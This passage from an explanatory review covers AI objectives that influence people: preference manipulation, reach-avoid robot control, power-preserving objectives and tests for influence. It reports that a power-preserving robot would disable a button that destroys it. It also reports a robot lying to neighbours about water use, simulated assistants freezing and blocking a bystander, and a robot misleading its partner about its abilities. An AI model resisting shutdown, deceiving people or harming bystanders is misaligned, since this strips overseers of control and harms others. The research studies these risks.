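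| ParetoUD | Every state of mind that the person could reach | May permit only doing nothing |

Initial reward can go wrong because it ignores whatever the person later comes to want, which is also why it looks safe. In the paper's example, Derek longs to be a poet. His assistant encourages him, he becomes a poet and hates it, and the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved.

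The most cautious proposal, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other policy beats in one state of mind without doing worse in another. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. The original Bob objects to being converted, and he would also object to showing more conspiracy theories to a Bob who already believes them.

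We can't tell from the numbers alone whether influence is legitimate. If the system had introduced Bob to exercise instead of conspiracy theories, and he went from hating it to loving it, the same −100 and 100 would describe a change that many people would welcome. The examples are deliberately simple, so they prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that systems could make acceptable trade-offs without a perfect objective, as people do when they help each other.

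### Influence within safety limits

Protecting people's preferences does little for a driver who brakes when a robot car cuts in, because the incident doesn't change what the driver wants. The danger is a collision, which designers can define much more easily than an illegitimate change of mind. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) describes a method that lets a robot influence people as long as it can still avoid a collision.

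In a *reach-avoid game*, the robot tries to reach a target without entering a dangerous state, while an imagined opponent tries to stop it. In slightly changed notation, the value of a situation x is

V(x) = max{ c(x), min{ d(x), min over robot actions of max over human actions of V(next x) } }

Here c(x) is above 0 if there is a collision, and d(x) is 0 or less once the robot has reached its target. V(x) is 0 or less only if there is no collision now and the robot either has reached its target or has an action that still lets it get there safely, whatever the person does next.

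A robot that assumes a person might do anything is too timid. Pandya and colleagues have the robot guard only against movements that are plausible under a learned model, given the robot's plan. The robot also tracks its uncertainty about the person during the encounter. Suppose a person and a robot are both reaching for a mug. The robot can keep going if the person is likely to switch to a bottle, but only while it could still avoid their arm if they didn't switch.

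The researchers ran 1,000 simulated trials with two arms and four objects. They call their method SLIDE.

| Controller | Collisions | Reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety control | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Simple safety shield | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Prepares for any human movement | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Predicts movement but ignores the robot's influence | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
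| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was about a quarter faster than the two other reach-avoid controllers. It had four or five more collisions in 1,000 trials, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

The simulated person was easy to influence because the researchers programmed them to switch whenever the robot seemed to be after the same kind of object. The safety argument also depends on the real person's movements staying within the predicted range. Even a perfect version would limit only the harm that designers can write into c(x). For example, the plate-carrying robot could mislead its partner without coming near a collision.

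### Robots that protect people's power

A broader aim is to preserve people's power to reach many possible goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a robot with no task reward that tries to maintain and increase this power without guessing which goals people have.

For each possible goal, the robot estimates C, the discounted probability that the person would reach it if they wanted to. The person's power is

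I = log₂ Σ C²

where the sum runs over the possible goals. (The exponent can be any number above 1, but Heitzig and Potham favour 2.) Someone who can certainly reach any of four goals has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If each attempt would succeed only half the time, they have log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. The formula therefore favours options that people can rely on.

To combine several people, the robot uses

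P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where ξ sets how strongly it protects the least powerful. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, P is about −0.09, although the total number of bits is the same. A robot that helped its owner by trapping a visitor would score badly.

Heitzig and Potham show in small mathematical models that a robot whose objective is to preserve human power would ask for confirmation before irreversible actions and make binding commitments about its future behaviour, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. It would usually let people pause it. But for most settings of the model, it would take away one important power by disabling a button that destroys it, because pressing the button would permanently deprive people of its help.

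The authors also worry that the robot might manipulate what people expect of one another. Suppose neighbours share a well, and each saves water only if they believe the others already do, so nobody is saving. A robot could tell each of them that everyone else is saving water, which would make the well last longer and leave them all with more options. The objective favours the lie because it measures what people can achieve, not whether their beliefs are true.

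Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot's own model predicts. This would discourage the lie about the well if the robot could tell what people believed. But if the robot's model were wrong, the penalty would encourage the robot to spread its mistakes. The penalty also would not cover false beliefs about the robot itself, such as how hard it is for the robot to carry plates. The proposal has not yet been tested in experiments, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break it.

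### Helping one person at another's expense

Experiments with a related objective show why it matters whose power the robot counts. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates an assistant that shares a small grid with a user and a bystander. It measures a person's *empowerment* as the amount of information their actions carry about where they will be a few steps later. If the assistant blocks every route, all of the person's actions lead to the same place and their empowerment is zero.

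The assistant trained either to increase the user's empowerment or to help the user reach an inferred goal. Its reward never included the bystander. The researchers then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant moved at random.

| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant increased user's empowerment | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant helped with user's goal |
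|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% of layouts | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal themselves. Those that could freeze the bystander often did so when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-helping assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference.

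The paper's definition of harm includes any loss, however small, so an assistant that made no difference on average could still count as harmful in about half the layouts. The 96% rate is far above that level, but most of the other rates are not. Another limitation is that the user and bystander were path-planning programs that never adapted to the assistant.

Yang and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. A plain sum also allows one person to lose a lot if another gains enough, which the formula from Heitzig and Potham is designed to prevent. Both approaches require the robot to know who the bystanders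 are and what they can do, which is difficult on a busy street.

### Testing for influence

Whichever remedy designers choose, they need to check whether the finished robot still influences people. Carroll and colleagues (2024) define influence as a difference between how a person develops with the system's policy and how they would develop if the system did nothing. Yang and colleagues compare a learned policy with a reference policy, which is more practical for a robot that has to act.

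A tester could apply this to the corridor by randomly assigning people to meet one of two identical-looking robots, one running the learned policy and the other a reference policy. The best reference is often the same robot trained on one interaction at a time, because comparing the two isolates the effect of the longer horizon. A robot that always gives way is a poor reference, since people learn to take advantage of it.

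Suppose people wait on 60% of days with the learned policy and 20% with the reference. The tester still has to find out whether the learned policy's effect on people benefits the robot. If we ignore losses from any standoffs, the robot earns 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 a day. If people behaved as they did in the reference group, it would earn 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. The change in behaviour is therefore worth 0.8 a day to the robot.

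With one yes-or-no observation per person, just over 20 people per group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes about 290 per group, far more than took part in most of the robot experiments described earlier. Observing each person many times helps, as long as the analysis treats each person, not each encounter, as the independent unit.

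The test must also last long enough for people to adapt, as the drivers did when they stopped giving way. Afterwards, the tester could have everyone meet the reference robot. If those who had met the learned policy still waited more often than the others, the influence would have outlasted the policy that caused it. For helper robots, testers should also ask people what they think the robot can do and compare their answers with what it can actually do. This would reveal the plate carrier's influence, even though its partner sees nothing unusual about fetching the plates.

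Averages can still hide influence over a few people. A group of 290 would include about six people susceptible to the chatbot that encouraged harmful habits in only 2% of its users. A tester would have a better chance of catching it by recruiting people likely to be susceptible and analysing their results separately.
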